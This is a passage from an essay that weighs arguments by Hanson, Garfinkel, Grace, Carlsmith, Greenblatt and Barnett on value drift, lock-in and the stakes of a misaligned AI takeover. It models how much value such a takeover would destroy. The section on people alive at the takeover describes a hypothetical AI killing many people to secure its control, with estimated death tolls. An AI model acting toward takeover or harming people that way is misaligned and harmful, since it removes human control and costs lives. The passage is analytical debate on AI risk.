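Robin Hanson thinks people compare an AI future with a human future that was never available, in which values stay much as they are. His *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) responds to a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In his summary, they claim that nobody can predict from a mind's training what it will want once it is much more powerful, and that most of the things it could want would lead it to kill us. They also claim that minds that feel joy are rare, so the AI's future would contain little of value.

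Hanson objects that this reasoning would condemn any descendants whom training or natural selection had changed. He says it implies that if people can't predict what a large group of such descendants will want, they should expect that group to kill everyone weaker, whether its members are machines or humans. He doubts joy is rare, and he thinks culture makes human desires very changeable too. Some people answer that AI would change faster, but Hanson doesn't see why clock time should matter rather than how much the beings experience.

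In *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI*, Ben Garfinkel, like Assadi, uses the spread of farming as an example of a change that nobody chose, along with slavery and stricter hierarchies. He thinks that as long as competition is strong or values drift a lot at random, no generation gets to choose the future, so it is unclear what "losing control" of it means.

He suggests some clearer worries. Even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives. His example is *The Matrix*, where people may have about as much control over the long-run future as hunter-gatherers did, but much less over their own lives. Future people might also be unusually dissatisfied with their world, or humanity might miss a rare chance to take control of its future by coordinating and locking some things in.

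Garfinkel thinks that human biology strongly biases people towards certain values, and that AI systems needn't share those biases. AI's effects could therefore be much worse by present standards than farming's were by the standards of hunter-gatherers, even if neither hunter-gatherers nor people today ever had much control over the future.

The AI researcher Katja Grace defended a similar position in a conversation with Hanson, which the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. She thinks people's ways of getting what they want have changed a lot, while core values such as enjoying one's experiences have changed much less. Hanson answers that ancient people cared less about happiness than people do now. He also asks how general a value has to be before losing it matters. Someone might accept losing a song if people still liked hip hop, losing hip hop if they still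 liked music, and losing music if they still enjoyed something difficult and expressive. He sees no principle for deciding where to stop.

Grace replies that people have a reason to preserve whatever they value. She can't say exactly what her most basic values are, but she is sure that a world where a number in a ledger keeps growing and nobody enjoys anything would not include them. Hanson expects AI systems to have real values and experiences, because companies will sell more systems if those systems behave as though they share human values. He guesses customers would pay at least 5% more for an assistant or cook that had experiences, but Grace suspects they might prefer one without them.

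Her ledger example is closer to the case of a misaligned AI. Hanson's expectation is mainly a reason to doubt that such an AI will take over. Carlsmith also thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AI systems will have human-like values from the idea that companies will train them to fit into the human economy.

But suppose Hanson is right that human values would drift until they produced a future that is worthless by today's standards. Carlsmith says that people who care about the future would then need to exert more control over it. If *b* fell from 0.5 to 0.01, an AI takeover would destroy little additional value, but only because the other 0.49 would be lost anyway. Preventing that loss would be as important as preventing a takeover had seemed before.

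Trying to control future values makes many people uneasy, including Carlsmith. Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor test, because nearly everyone is glad to have been given their own values instead of different ones, and even beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be. He would ask instead whether the Greeks, after reflection, would be glad that they didn't make us more like them. If Aristotle would have concluded on reflection that slavery was wrong, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

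Hanson and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz disagree about how the Greeks would answer. In Lantz's paraphrase of their conversation, Mowshowitz expects most ancient people to endorse most modern values on reflection. Hanson thinks many would object that people no longer worship their gods, respect their elders or put family duty before romance. He also thinks that arguments have rarely done much to change values. If so, there is less reason to expect that people today would endorse future changes.

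### The people alive at the takeover

A takeover could kill billions of people, and the end of the lock-in a million years later wouldn't help them. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, guesses that about half of the people alive at the time would die. He combines a 25% chance of extinction with an average of 35% of people dying if humanity survives. Some would die in the takeover itself, because an AI that wasn't yet secure might find it useful to kill many people.

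A million-year lock-in would be no better than a permanent one for the dead, or for survivors who lived out normal lifespans under the AI. An end within 20 years would matter enormously to the survivors, but arguments about errors and drift over cosmic time give no reason to expect the lock-in to end that soon. The end date could matter to people the AI kept alive indefinitely, perhaps as digital minds. Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive might take around a trillionth of the AI's resources.

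These deaths are a reason to prevent a takeover whatever the values of *r* and *b*. Barnett agrees, although he thinks AI is very unlikely to directly cause human extinction.

### Shaping what follows without stopping change

If a takeover did happen, a shorter lock-in would often help less than a better aftermath. Formation Research's proposals to give AI systems noise or a limited lifespan aim to reduce *T*. Suppose a lock-in would otherwise fill half the available time, with *b* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.01. Cutting it to a thousandth of the available time would reduce the loss only from 0.495 to 0.49. Raising *r* to 0.1 without shortening the lock-in would reduce it to 0.45.

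Giving AI systems even a weak preference for keeping people alive might raise *r*, because humans could then return to power. A preference for leaving some star systems untouched would preserve resources for whoever came next. Neither is a substitute for preventing the takeover, and developers who failed to give an AI the goals they intended might also fail to give it these preferences.

Even well-aligned AI might not prevent the losses Garfinkel describes, because humanity could miss its chance to coordinate even if AI systems did roughly what their users wanted. He compares this to the Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear weapons, which failed because of politics rather than the bombs' design. This gives people who assumed that solving alignment was nearly enough a reason to put more effort into coordination.

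But coordination strong enough to prevent drift could cause the stagnation it was meant to avoid. Barnett thinks that a regime of caution would need coercion and would restrict people's freedom to experiment. He also leans against delaying AI by a century for more alignment research, partly because he expects the delay to make widespread restrictions on innovation and large-scale rot more likely. According to Lantz, Hanson fears a civilisation that controls its descendants so tightly that it never leaves the Solar System and slowly decays. He would rather have descendants who spread through space with values very different from his own.

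Grace asks whether people could delay change until they had more control over future values. Hanson doubts that this would make a difference in the long run, because people learn about many things only by doing them. He thinks that if engineers in 1960 had spent 20 years thinking about computers without building any, they probably wouldn't have come up with much.

A temporary delay would put very few galaxies out of reach. If we waited 1,000 years to leave the Solar System, we would lose only about one in five million of those we can reach now. The greater danger is that a government able to prevent unwanted change for 1,000 years could use that time to secure another 1,000, and so create a lock-in of its own. And if Barnett is right about what AI could do for medicine, even a ten-year delay would lead to hundreds of millions of deaths.
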